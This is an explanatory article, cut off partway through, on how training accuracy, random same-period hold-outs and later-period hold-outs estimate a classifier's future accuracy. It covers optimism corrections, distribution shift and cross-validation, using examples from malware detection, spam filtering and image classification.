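# In-sample and out-of-sample accuracy as tests of whether a classifier holds up over time

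## Training data, unseen data and later data

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each new case to a class. A spam filter, for example, sorts mail into spam and legitimate mail. Reports on a classifier usually give two accuracy figures. Training accuracy, or in-sample accuracy, is the share of the training examples that the classifier labels correctly. Out-of-sample accuracy is the share it labels correctly among examples not used in training. Someone who plans to use the classifier next year would rather know its accuracy on next year's cases, which can't be measured yet. How well the two figures predict that accuracy depends largely on when the test examples date from.

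### How a classifier learns and how people score it

Drebin, a widely studied detector of malicious Android apps, is a convenient example because its rule is so simple. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, rebuilt it to study how malware detectors age. Drebin turns each app into a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission or calls a certain system function. Their collection of apps yielded more than two million such facts. Training attaches a weight to each one, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the facts that hold for it:

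f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if fact i holds for the app and 0 if it does not. An app that scores above a threshold counts as malware. The learning algorithm searches for weights that put the known malware above the threshold and the known harmless apps below it, and the weights stay fixed after training. Some of them will fit chance patterns in the training apps, so training accuracy tends to be too high.

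Suppose such a detector classifies 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. Kan and colleagues also used a malware share of 10 percent, after comparing estimates for Android that ranged from 6 to about 16 percent. The detector's results fit in a small table called a confusion table.

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless apps | 40 | 860 | 900 |

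*Accuracy* is the share of all apps with the right label, (80 + 860) / 1,000, or 94 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. *Recall* is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either lowers it. Here it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

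The 94 percent looks much better than the 0.73 because 860 of the 940 correct labels belong to harmless apps. Accuracy also counts every mistake as equally bad. Fawcett objected to this in *"In vivo" spam filtering* because letting a spam message through is a slight irritation, while deleting a legitimate one may be a serious loss.

Another score, the *AUC* (area under the curve), measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious app has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives a rough AUC if "flagged" and "passed" are treated as the only two scores. Of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, 80 × 860 = 68,800 are in the right order, with the malicious app flagged and the harmless one passed. Another 20 × 40 = 800 are in the wrong order, and the remaining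 20,400 are ties. Counting half the ties, the AUC is (68,800 + 10,200) / 90,000, or about 0.88. The detector's full numerical scores would separate most of the tied pairs, and the AUC would change accordingly.

### Three sets of test examples

A tester can compute any of these scores on the training data, a same-period hold-out or a later-period hold-out. A same-period hold-out contains examples from the same period as the training data, which the developer sets aside at random before training. In a later-period hold-out, every example dates from after the training data.

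In medical statistics, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the score on the training data "apparent performance". They class a random hold-out as a form of internal validation, and call a test on data from a different period temporal validation. Some studies report a version of all three. *Development of Mathematical Models Evaluating Presence of Coronary Calcification*, a study of heart disease, describes fitting models to a training set, correcting their training scores by repeated resampling, which serves the same purpose as a same-period hold-out, and testing the models separately on patients seen in 2023.

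The term "out-of-sample" does not distinguish between the two hold-outs. *Learning Bounds and the Test Set*, a tutorial, estimates out-of-sample error by holding back part of the existing sample. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* uses the term for performance on unseen cases and gives an external group of patients as its example. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, defines generalisation error as the expected loss "on a random future example" under a heading about training and test sets. That wording is harmless if the future resembles the past, but otherwise a random part of last year's data is a poor substitute for a future example.

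The difference can be very large. Kan and colleagues tested Drebin on Android apps from 2014 to 2018, with malware at 10 percent. In one test they used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 onwards, the F1 score was 0.47. Both figures are out-of-sample. (The drop is not purely an effect of age, since cross-validation also trained the detector on examples from all five years instead of one.)

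### A gap with two parts

Write A(train), A(same) and A(later) for the accuracy of one fixed classifier on its training data, on a same-period hold-out and on a later-period hold-out. Then:

A(train) − A(later) = [A(train) − A(same)] + [A(same) − A(later)]

A(same) cancels, so the equation always holds. It is useful because the two brackets have different causes. The first, A(train) − A(same), is the *optimism*, the amount by which the training score overstates accuracy on unseen cases from the same period. The second, A(same) − A(later), is the *time loss*, the drop in accuracy from unseen cases in the training period to unseen cases from afterwards.

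If a classifier scores 99 percent on its training data, 94 percent on a same-period hold-out and 87 percent on later data, the gap between training and later accuracy is 12 points. The 5-point drop from training data to the hold-out is optimism, and the 7-point drop from the hold-out to later data is loss over time.

Somebody who has only the 99 and the 87 cannot tell how much of the 12-point drop is optimism and how much is time loss. If the same-period score had been 98, the drop would have been 1 point of optimism and 11 of time loss; if it had been 88, it would have been 11 of optimism and 1 of time loss. The split matters because the remedies differ. A classifier with 11 points of optimism has fitted accidents in its training set, and its developer should look for more examples or a simpler rule. A classifier with 11 points of time loss learned its own period well, and its developer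 should look for recent examples, since more from the same period would help little.

A good same-period score also doesn't guarantee a small time loss. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image classifiers to tell male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. They trained each classifier on all portraits up to some year, then tested it on unseen portraits from the end of the training period and on portraits from later years. Their "decay" is time loss averaged over many such cut-off years. Their best convolutional networks, which process images by combining small local patterns, scored about 93 percent within the period and about 79 percent afterwards. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image layout lost only 7 points, but it fell from 69 percent to 62 percent, so the convolutional networks were still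 the better choice for later portraits.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also used intermediate terms to split the change in error into three parts, due to years of tuning models against the old test set, differences between the old and new images, and random sampling. They wrote that for a single model it is unclear how to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of different images, which is the same difficulty as above. Comparing many models helped, because newer models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set but lost less accuracy on the new one, so tuning was unlikely to be the cause.

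A later-period score may fall because somebody gathered or cleaned the later examples differently, so a measured "time loss" may not be due to time. Recht and colleagues closely followed ImageNet's original collection procedure and drew images uploaded in a similar time frame, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. They traced the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. A(same) − A(later) measures the effect of time only if the two hold-outs differ in their dates and in little else. The hold-outs also have to be large enough to limit the effect of chance. With 1,000 examples in each, the 7-point time loss in the example has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either side, at 95 percent confidence.

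### What changes between one period and the next

When a classifier loses accuracy over time, the cause is usually *distribution shift*, a change in the cases it receives or in their correct labels. If x is the input (such as a message or an app) and y is its correct label, three things can change: P(x), the mix of inputs; P(y), the frequency of each class; and P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls these changes covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, respectively. The paper proposed fixed definitions because researchers had been using different names for the same change and the same name for different changes.

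**Change in the inputs.** In April 2003 spammers began to advertise packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and Fawcett reports that the campaign swamped inboxes and then quickly faded. It changed the mix of messages but not what counted as spam, since an unsolicited advertisement from a stranger would have been spam the year before too. By definition, this kind of shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so a rule that labels every possible input correctly stays correct however the mix changes. Few learned rules are that accurate, and a filter that is right only about the sort of mail in its training data can fail badly when another sort arrives.

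**Change in the class frequencies.** Fawcett combined one archive of spam with his own legitimate mail from 2002 and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67 to 99 percent. Such a shift can change accuracy even when the classifier performs exactly as well as before on each class. If malware in the confusion table rises from 10 to 50 percent of the 1,000 apps, the detector still catches 80 percent of the malicious apps, now 400 out of 500, and still passes about 96 percent of the harmless ones, now 478 out of 500. Its accuracy drops from 94 to 88 percent, but its F1 score rises from 0.73 to 0.87 because fewer harmless apps produce fewer false alarms, which improves precision. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware among their test apps, precision likewise rose while recall stayed about the same.

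A correct rule stays correct when class frequencies change if every input has one definite label. A malicious app, for example, is malicious however common such apps are. But if the classes overlap, so that the same input can belong to either, the best label can depend on how common each class is. Suppose some wording is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. When 67 percent of mail is spam, a message with that wording has about a 17 percent chance of being spam, and the filter should let it through. When 99 percent of mail is spam, the chance is about 91 percent, so the best label changes to spam even though neither spammers nor ordinary correspondents have changed how they write.

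The correct label for an input can change after a classifier is trained. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) gives the example of users who begin to mark a category of normal email as spam. The messages are the same as before, but a rule that classified them correctly is now wrong, and more care in the original training could not have prevented this.

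The kind of shift can depend on the classifier's input. Fawcett notes that the word "nigeria" was not a strong predictor of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asked for help moving funds out of a Nigerian bank. For a filter that uses single words, the scam changed the relation between that word and the label, but for someone reading the whole message, it was a new kind of fraud that fit the existing meaning of "spam". In practice, the shifts also occur together. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) treats data that evolve over time as subject to all three at once. A time loss of 7 points could therefore have quite different causes, including a change in class frequencies alone.

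### Four views on the right test

Researchers disagree about which test a developer should run. Collins and colleagues recommend training a new model on all the available data and, unless the dataset is very large, correcting the training score for optimism. They leave tests on new data to later studies. Machine learning developers usually hold out a random part of the data from the same period, and Cai and Ye found that models chosen on such a hold-out did better on later data than those chosen on the most recent part of the training period. Kan and colleagues insist that every training example must predate every test example, because otherwise the classifier learns from information from the future. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that even a good result on one later period proves little, and that testers should follow performance across many places and over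 time.

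## The case for training accuracy with a correction

A statistician can often estimate a classifier's optimism without holding back any examples, and subtract it from the training accuracy. This approach suits simple rules and small datasets but fails for large neural networks. Even where it works, it estimates accuracy only for the period the data come from.

### Why training accuracy is too high

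A developer who measures training accuracy uses the same labels to choose the rule and to score it. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, traced the bias in the training score to this double use and worked out its size. When the rule fits chance variation in the labels, its score rises because the developer tests it against those same labels.

To measure the effect, imagine returning to the N training inputs and drawing a fresh label for each one, with the same chances as before. If the inputs are patients' records, each fresh label is the outcome for another patient with exactly the same record. Write the labels as 0 and 1. For one training example, let y be the observed label, y′ the fresh label and ŷ the label that the trained rule predicts. The rule makes a mistake when exactly one of the two labels is 1, so:

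mistake on the observed label = y + ŷ − 2yŷ

mistake on the fresh label = y′ + ŷ − 2y′ŷ

Each expression equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Now subtract the first from the second and average over many repetitions of the whole process, with new training labels, a newly trained rule and new fresh labels each time. On average y and y′ are equal, so they cancel. The fresh label played no part in training, so the average of y′ŷ is just the average of y times the average of ŷ. That leaves 2[E(yŷ) − E(y)E(ŷ)], where E stands for the average, and the bracket is the covariance of y and ŷ. Averaging over all N examples gives Efron's formula:

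expected optimism = (2/N) × [Cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + Cov(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + Cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)]

with the sum running over all N examples. Each covariance measures how strongly an example's own label sways the prediction for that example. If somebody fixed the rule before seeing any labels, every covariance is zero and there is no optimism. The derivation doesn't depend on which learning algorithm produced the rule. It does compare training accuracy with accuracy on fresh labels *at the same inputs*, whereas a same-period hold-out has new inputs too. For simple rules this makes little difference, but for neural networks it matters a great deal.

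A rule that memorises its training data always predicts the observed label, so the covariance between prediction and label equals the variance of the label. If the labels are coin flips, the variance is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the optimism is 2 × ¼, or 50 percentage points. The rule scores 100 percent in training and 50 percent on fresh labels.

Suppose instead that every input has one correct label, but an annotator flips 10 percent of the labels at random. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the optimism is 18 points, and the memorising rule scores 100 percent in training and 82 percent on fresh labels. A direct count also gives 82 percent, because the observed and fresh labels agree when both are correct (81 percent of the time) or both are flipped (1 percent). A rule that always gave the correct label would score 90 percent on either set, which is 10 points below the memorising rule in training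 and 8 points above it on fresh labels.

Most rules fall between memorising the labels and ignoring them. If the inputs in the coin-flip example come in groups of three identical inputs, and the rule predicts each group's majority label, a label matches its group's majority three quarters of the time, so training accuracy is 75 percent. With groups of 25 it is about 58 percent. Accuracy on fresh labels is 50 percent in both cases. The more examples the rule averages over, the less each label affects its own prediction.

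Efron illustrated the correction with a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal kicks. He fitted a logistic regression, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to predict from the distance whether a kick would succeed. The curve was wrong about 31 of the 100 kicks, and he estimated the optimism at 1.2 points, which lowers the accuracy from 69 to about 68 percent. When he refitted the curve to a random 20 of the kicks, it was wrong about 8 of them, and he estimated the optimism at 6.6 points, which lowers the accuracy from 60 to about 53 percent.

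Choosing among many rules also creates optimism, even without fitting any of them to the data. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 unrelated rules on 100 examples with coin-flip labels. Each rule should score about 50 percent, give or take 5 points, but the best will score around 66 percent. On fresh labels, it will score 50 percent like the rest. Efron's formula covers this case if ŷ is the chosen rule's prediction, because a label that happens to be 1 makes the rules that predict 1 for that example more likely to be chosen. More data reduces the optimism, and with 10,000 examples the best rule would score only about 52 percent.

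### Corrections and their assumptions

In practice nobody can redraw the labels, so a correction has to estimate the covariances or bound the optimism some other way.

*Mallows' Cp*, from 1973, is a correction for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. The score here is the average squared error. For a regression with p weights and noise of variance σ², the covariances add up to pσ², so the corrected error is:

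training error + 2pσ²/N

With 10 weights, 200 examples and a noise variance σ² of 4, the correction is 0.4. The formula requires the noise to have the same variance at every input and to be uncorrelated between examples. It also requires a value for σ², which people usually get by fitting a larger model that they trust to contain the true relation. In a small simulation by Efron, using a larger model than necessary for this step did no harm.

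*Akaike's information criterion* (AIC) applies to models that give probabilities. It adds 2p to the deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed labels. The addition is 2p/N per example, so for Efron's two-number curve it is 0.04 per kick with 100 kicks and 0.2 with 20. AIC assumes that the developer fitted the model by maximum likelihood, that there are many examples for each adjustable number, and that the model can come close to the true probabilities.

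Neither correction is in percentage points of accuracy. According to NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, counting parameters works approximately for yes-or-no labels with a probability-based score, but not in general for the share of wrong labels. An extra weight may shift many probabilities slightly without moving any of them across the threshold, or it may move several across at once. To correct accuracy, the statistician therefore has to use the covariances instead of a parameter count.

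Efron gave two ways to do this. One is a formula for logistic regression, which produced the estimates for the kicks. The other is a simulation that works for any rule. It treats the model's fitted probabilities as the true ones, uses them to draw new labels for all the training inputs, retrains the model, and measures how far each prediction moves with its own label. About 200 repetitions gave reasonable estimates. With many more, the simulation estimated the optimism at 1.2 points for the 100 kicks and 5.9 points for the 20, close to the formula's 1.2 and 6.6.

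*Complexity bounds* come from statistical learning theory, and they limit how far training accuracy can stray for any rule that the algorithm might have chosen. The simplest bound covers a list of M rules that somebody wrote down in advance. With 95 percent probability, the training accuracy of every rule on the list is within

√[ln(40M) / (2N)]

of its accuracy on new cases. For 1,000 rules and 100 examples this comes to 23 points, which is more than the 16 points by which the lucky winner overshot. For 10,000 examples it is 2.3 points.

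Most algorithms choose from infinitely many rules, since a weight can take any value. For these, the theory replaces the length of the list with a measure of flexibility called the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). It is the largest number of examples for which the available rules can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that a guarantee of this type exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and is stronger when the dimension is smaller. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

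A developer can use such a bound as a penalty. In *structural risk minimisation*, the developer arranges the possible rules into classes of increasing flexibility and picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for its class. Unlike Cp and AIC, this method works directly with accuracy, covers new inputs and needs no model of the noise. But the bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution of data, so it is usually far too loose to serve as an estimate. It also assumes that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

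All these corrections can fall short if the developer makes further choices afterwards. Somebody who fits ten models, corrects each score and reports the best one has allowed for the fitting but not for the selection. *Excess Optimism* (2016) is named after this extra bias and analyses it for models tuned with a relative of Cp. It also notes that an unbiased formula for the optimism is hard to find for general measures of error, though resampling can give an approximate answer.

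### What holding data out costs

Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training and even fewer for scoring. Suppose a hospital has 200 patient records and holds out 40. If the classifier labels 85 percent of the 40 correctly, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 11 percentage points either way. For a score on all 200 records, it would be about 5 points, plus any uncertainty the correction adds. This is partly why Collins and colleagues advise training on all the data. With a million records, the loss from holding out a tenth is negligible.

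Efron tested a correction for training accuracy on small samples, fitting a logistic regression to 20 examples in each of 100 simulated trials. The model's expected error averaged 25.4 percent on the training labels and 34.2 percent on fresh labels, an optimism of 8.8 points. His formula and leave-one-out cross-validation both estimated this optimism almost correctly on average, but the cross-validation estimates varied more than four times as much from trial to trial. Efron called the comparison somewhat unfair because cross-validation estimates the error on new inputs. Its disadvantage was also smaller for estimates of the error rate itself.

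The correction removed most of the bias. The raw training error was too low in 80 percent of the trials, and the corrected error was too low in 54 percent. But the formula estimates the average optimism of a training procedure, and the optimism of a particular classifier can be quite different from that average. In these trials, the estimate tended to be *smaller* when the actual optimism was larger, with a correlation of −0.84.

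The best-known defence of using all the data comes from economic forecasting. In *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian (2005) compared two ways to test whether one variable, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, helps to predict another, such as stock returns. An economist can run a significance test on the whole sample, or fit a model to the early data and check whether the variable improves forecasts of the rest. The first test often finds a relation when the second doesn't, and many economists conclude that the relation was an accident of the sample. Inoue and Kilian argued instead that the second test is more likely to miss a real relation, because splitting the sample loses information.

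Inoue and Kilian did not accept that whole-sample tests are more prone to false alarms. An irrelevant variable always improves the fit a little, but an ordinary significance test already allows for that. Whole-sample and out-of-sample tests therefore raise false alarms at the same rate, at least in large samples, if the economist uses the right threshold for each. They differ in power, which is how often they detect a relation that exists. The earlier working paper, Inoue and Kilian (2002), compared the tests by simulation, with the early data making up between 30 and 70 percent of the sample. The whole-sample tests had more power at every setting when there was a single candidate variable.

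A hold-out doesn't prevent a search for good results either. A researcher who has seen how one variable does on the held-out data can try another. Several researchers can produce the same bias unintentionally if each tries one variable and journals publish only the successes. Inoue and Kilian calculated stricter thresholds to allow for such a search. With two candidate variables, a whole-sample test for an effect in one direction still had more power than any of the hold-out tests. A whole-sample test for an effect in either direction sometimes had less power than hold-out tests that refitted the model before each new forecast.

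Diebold (2015) took a similar position in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. He had helped devise a standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts, and he objected to economists using it on held-out stretches of old data to compare models. He argued that full-sample comparisons are simpler and more convincing for that purpose, and that holding data out does not necessarily protect well against overfitting. He still thought held-out comparisons were useful for learning how models had performed in particular historical episodes.

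These papers are about forecasting tests of whether a relation exists or which model is better, whereas a developer wants to know how often a classifier will be right. The argument about lost information and the warning about searches also apply to classifiers. The argument about false alarms is harder to apply, because somebody has to work out the right threshold. Inoue and Kilian could do so for linear models with a fixed list of candidate variables, but wrote that their method would be infeasible for nonlinear models because the number of possible models would be infinite.

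They also assumed that the statistical behaviour of the data stays the same over time. They pointed out that if it changes, a whole-sample test will, with enough data, usually detect a relation that held for only part of the sample, while a hold-out test may miss it. That makes the whole-sample test better for an economist who wants to know whether dividends ever predicted returns. But if the relation held in the first half of the sample and then disappeared, someone about to invest based on it would learn more from the failed hold-out test.

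### Networks that fit any labels

The corrections worked well for Efron's curve because two adjustable numbers can't do much to fit 100 labels. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again. The results below are for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

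| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three layers | 100% | 52% | 100% | 10% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing, while training accuracy hardly changed. The networks had between 1.3 and 1.8 million parameters, far more than there were training images. A larger network also learned random labels for about 95 percent of the roughly one million training images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

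This makes the usual complexity bounds useless for these networks. Such a bound depends on the network and the number of examples, and must hold whatever the labels are, so for the small Inception network it must allow for the 90-point gap that appeared with random labels. With true labels, it therefore guarantees an accuracy of only about 10 percent, while the network actually reached 86 percent. The usual measures against overfitting do not solve this problem, because Zhang and colleagues found that they improved test accuracy by a few points at most and that the Inception network generalised well without them.

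Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no bound on the gap can be tight in such cases. If 10 percent of labels are random errors, no classifier can be right about more than 90 percent of new labels. A network that fits every training label therefore has a gap of at least 10 points, however much data it learned from. But the network may still be close to the best possible classifier, so a gap of that size doesn't prove that it has failed. In the table, the small Inception network has a gap of 14 points and is easily the best of the three. All three networks have perfect training scores, so those scores can't be used to tell which is best.

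Efron's formula is a poor guide here because it keeps the inputs fixed. The earlier memorising rule scored 82 percent on fresh labels when 10 percent of labels were flipped. Every network that fits the flipped labels perfectly also scores 82 percent on fresh labels at the training inputs, since it repeats all the annotator's mistakes there. On new inputs, such networks can differ enormously. One may go wrong only very close to each flipped example and score nearly 90 percent, while another may do no better than guessing. The formula gives an optimism of 18 points for both.

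The same problem arises in regression. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that all models that fit the training data perfectly have the same expected squared error on fresh labels at the training inputs, which is twice the noise variance. For more general models, the p in Cp is replaced by a quantity called *degrees of freedom*. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that any model that fits N examples perfectly has exactly N degrees of freedom, so the correction is the same for a smooth, accurate model and an erratic one.

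For simple models, the choice between old and new inputs matters much less. In Efron's simulation with 20 examples, new inputs raised the error by only about half a percentage point. Patil and colleagues' results for ordinary linear regression show that the difference grows with the number of weights. Suppose there are 100 examples, the true relation is linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution. With 10 weights, the expected optimism is 0.20σ² for fresh labels at the old inputs and 0.21σ² for new inputs. With 90 weights, the figures are 1.8σ² and 10.9σ², so a developer who relied on Cp would underestimate the optimism for new inputs by a factor of about six.

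Testing models on fresh labels at the training inputs can even lead a developer to choose the wrong one. Curth simulated a *nearest-neighbour* method, which predicts the average outcome of the k training examples most similar to a new one. When the outcomes contained no noise, k = 1 was always best at the training inputs, because each example's nearest neighbour is itself. On new inputs, an intermediate k was best. A developer with a perfect estimate of error at the training inputs would therefore still have chosen k = 1.

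Efron's simulation method doesn't help with a perfect fit either. It draws new labels from the model's fitted probabilities, and a network that has memorised its labels may give each one a probability close to 1. The simulated labels are then almost the same as the originals, so the estimated optimism is close to zero.

Patil and colleagues proposed a version of degrees of freedom based on new inputs, which expresses a model's complexity as the number of weights an ordinary linear regression would need to have the same optimism. In one of their examples, a regression with 100 examples and up to 300 weights, the error on new inputs first fell, then rose sharply as the number of weights approached 100, and then fell again. The best model had more weights than examples but fairly low complexity by the new measure, which helps explain why such a model can predict well. But to calculate the measure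 from real data, a developer must first estimate the error on new inputs, for example by cross-validation, and with that estimate the developer no longer needs to correct the training score.

A popular explanation for the success of large networks is that training tends to find the simplest of the many rules that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems are about the flexibility of a whole class of rules. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule with its accuracy on new cases. There is not yet an established formula for turning a network's perfect training score into a useful estimate of its accuracy on new cases, so researchers treat simple and flexible models differently. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, calls testing on unseen data essential for neural networks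 but not strictly necessary for economic models with only a few parameters.

### Labels that change after training

Even a perfect correction for optimism would leave out time loss. Efron's derivation assumes that the fresh labels have the same chances as the training labels. Suppose they don't. For training input i, let qᵢ be the probability that the label is 1 during the training period, qᵢ′ the same probability later, and pᵢ the probability that the trained rule predicts 1. Going through the derivation again with these probabilities gives the expected drop from training accuracy to later accuracy at the same inputs:

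(2/N) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)

The first term is the optimism, as before. The second is a loss over time that depends on the later probabilities qᵢ′, which cannot be calculated from the training data alone.

For example, suppose a spam filter always lets a certain kind of newsletter through. With spam coded as 1, pᵢ = 0 for these messages. If 5 percent of recipients considered them spam in the training period and 60 percent do so a year later, the filter's accuracy on them drops by 55 points, from 95 to 40 percent. If these newsletters make up a tenth of all mail, overall accuracy drops by 5.5 points. The covariances all stay the same, so the correction the developer calculated at training time would have been the same whether or not recipients were about to change their minds.

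The formula also can't account for a change in the mix of inputs, because it applies only to the training inputs. Complexity bounds cover new inputs, but only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Patil and colleagues discuss how to separate the effect of a shift in the inputs from other contributions to a model's complexity. But their measure starts from the error on new inputs, so under a shift someone would first have to know or estimate the error on the shifted inputs.

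## The case for a random hold-out from the same period

A developer who sets some examples aside before training can use them to estimate accuracy on unseen cases directly, without correcting the training score. This works for a large neural network as well as for a simple rule. When the examples have dates, people disagree about whether to pick the hold-out at random or by date.

### How a hold-out works

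Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled messages. For a simple hold-out, the developer shuffles them, puts 200 aside, trains a spam filter on the other 800 and counts how many of the 200 the filter labels correctly. Many developers *stratify* the split, giving each part the same share of spam as the whole.

A single split tests the filter on only a fifth of the messages, and an unlucky shuffle can distort the result. Ten-fold cross-validation, which Kan and colleagues used on Drebin, uses every message for testing once. The developer trains ten filters, tests each on a different part, or *fold*, of 100 messages, and averages the ten scores. The developer then trains a final filter on all 1,000 messages.

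*The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* describes this procedure for 103,262 tweets that people had labelled by sentiment. It states that the result can be used only if the training tweets are representative of the tweets the classifier will later classify.

The estimate is unbiased if all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Let A be the probability that the trained filter labels a new draw correctly. A held-out message played no part in training, so it is a new draw, and the filter has probability A of being right about it. The expected share of correct labels among m held-out messages is therefore

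(A + A + … + A) / m = A

with a standard error of √[A(1 − A)/m]. In the terms of Efron's formula, the covariance between prediction and label is zero for a held-out case, because its label had no influence on the rule. The held-out inputs are new as well, so the estimate doesn't have the weakness that made his formula a poor guide for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

Cross-validation adds a small bias because each of the ten filters learned from 900 messages, while the final one learned from all 1,000 and will usually be slightly better than their average. But the estimate is steadier. The average of several hold-out scores can't vary more than a single score from a training set of the same size, as *Local asymptotics of cross-validation in least-squares density estimation* (2021) points out for the problem of estimating the shape of a distribution.

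There is less agreement about the number of folds. *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (2010) gives the usual expectation that leaving out one case at a time produces little bias but a lot of variation, and that using fewer folds does the reverse. But *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) cites a result for linear regression in which the variation falls as the number of folds rises.

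A hold-out is a very good test of whether a classifier has learned a signal or memorised its examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, they could tell from test accuracy alone, without any theory of the network, that the networks had learned nothing useful.

Searching among many models can bias a hold-out score too, so developers often make two hold-outs. They use a *validation set* to choose the model and its settings, and a *test set* to score the final choice.

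### Random splits of dated examples

Suppose the messages date from 2021 to 2025. With a later-period hold-out, the developer might train the filter on the first four years and test it on 2025. This leaves the most recent messages, which are probably the most like next year's, out of training. The score also depends on a single year, which may have been unusually easy or hard. With a random hold-out, the training and test sets both cover all five years. With cross-validation, every message also contributes to the score, and the developer trains the final filter on all of them.

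Schnaubelt tested how much these advantages matter. He simulated series of 10,000 values in which each value depended on the ones before. He trained a model on the first four fifths of each series and measured its error on the last fifth, which stood in for the future. The error is the share of the variation that the model failed to predict. He then checked how well various methods could have estimated that error from the first four fifths alone. The table shows how far the estimates for a linear regression typically missed, in percentage points (the root mean square over 1,000 series). The growing-window method trains on everything up to some date, tests on the next stretch, and repeats this with later dates.

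| How the series changed | Random cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Growing window | Last 10 percent as hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Regular cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Sudden jumps in the average | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Steady weakening of the pattern | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The estimate from the last 10 percent of the data was much less reliable than cross-validation in a stable series and in one with regular cycles, where the future resembled some part of the past. Random cross-validation did worst when the average jumped or the pattern steadily weakened.

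Schnaubelt explains the results with an approximate formula for a simple model, which predicts each value by multiplying the previous one by a number φ. Leaving out a correction for change within the training period, the share of variation that the model predicts is about

φ(later)² − [φ(later) − φ(train)]² − [1 − φ(train)²] / n

where n is the number of training cases. The first term is the best possible score, the second is the loss from change over time, and the third is the loss from having limited data. If φ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the loss from change is 0.01. The loss from limited data is 0.032 with 20 training cases and 0.0006 with 1,000, and the two losses are equal at 64 cases. So a developer with very little data may lose more by cutting the training set short than by ignoring the dates. In Schnaubelt's simulations of number prediction with a 10 percent weakening of the pattern,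 cross-validation gave the best estimates for series of fewer than about 2,000 values.

The differences between methods were smaller in the classification task, where the model only had to predict whether the next value would be higher or lower. When the pattern weakened steadily, methods that test on later data became clearly better once the pattern had lost about 6 percent of its strength in the number-prediction task, but only at about 15 percent in the classification task, where a label can stay the same even when the underlying number shifts.

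### Choosing a model with a random split

Cai and Ye's study of tabular data is the most surprising evidence for random splits. They used TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets with dated records. Three are classification tasks: predicting whether a customer will accept an insurance plan, redeem an offer or default on a loan. The other five involve predicting a number, such as a house price or a delivery time.

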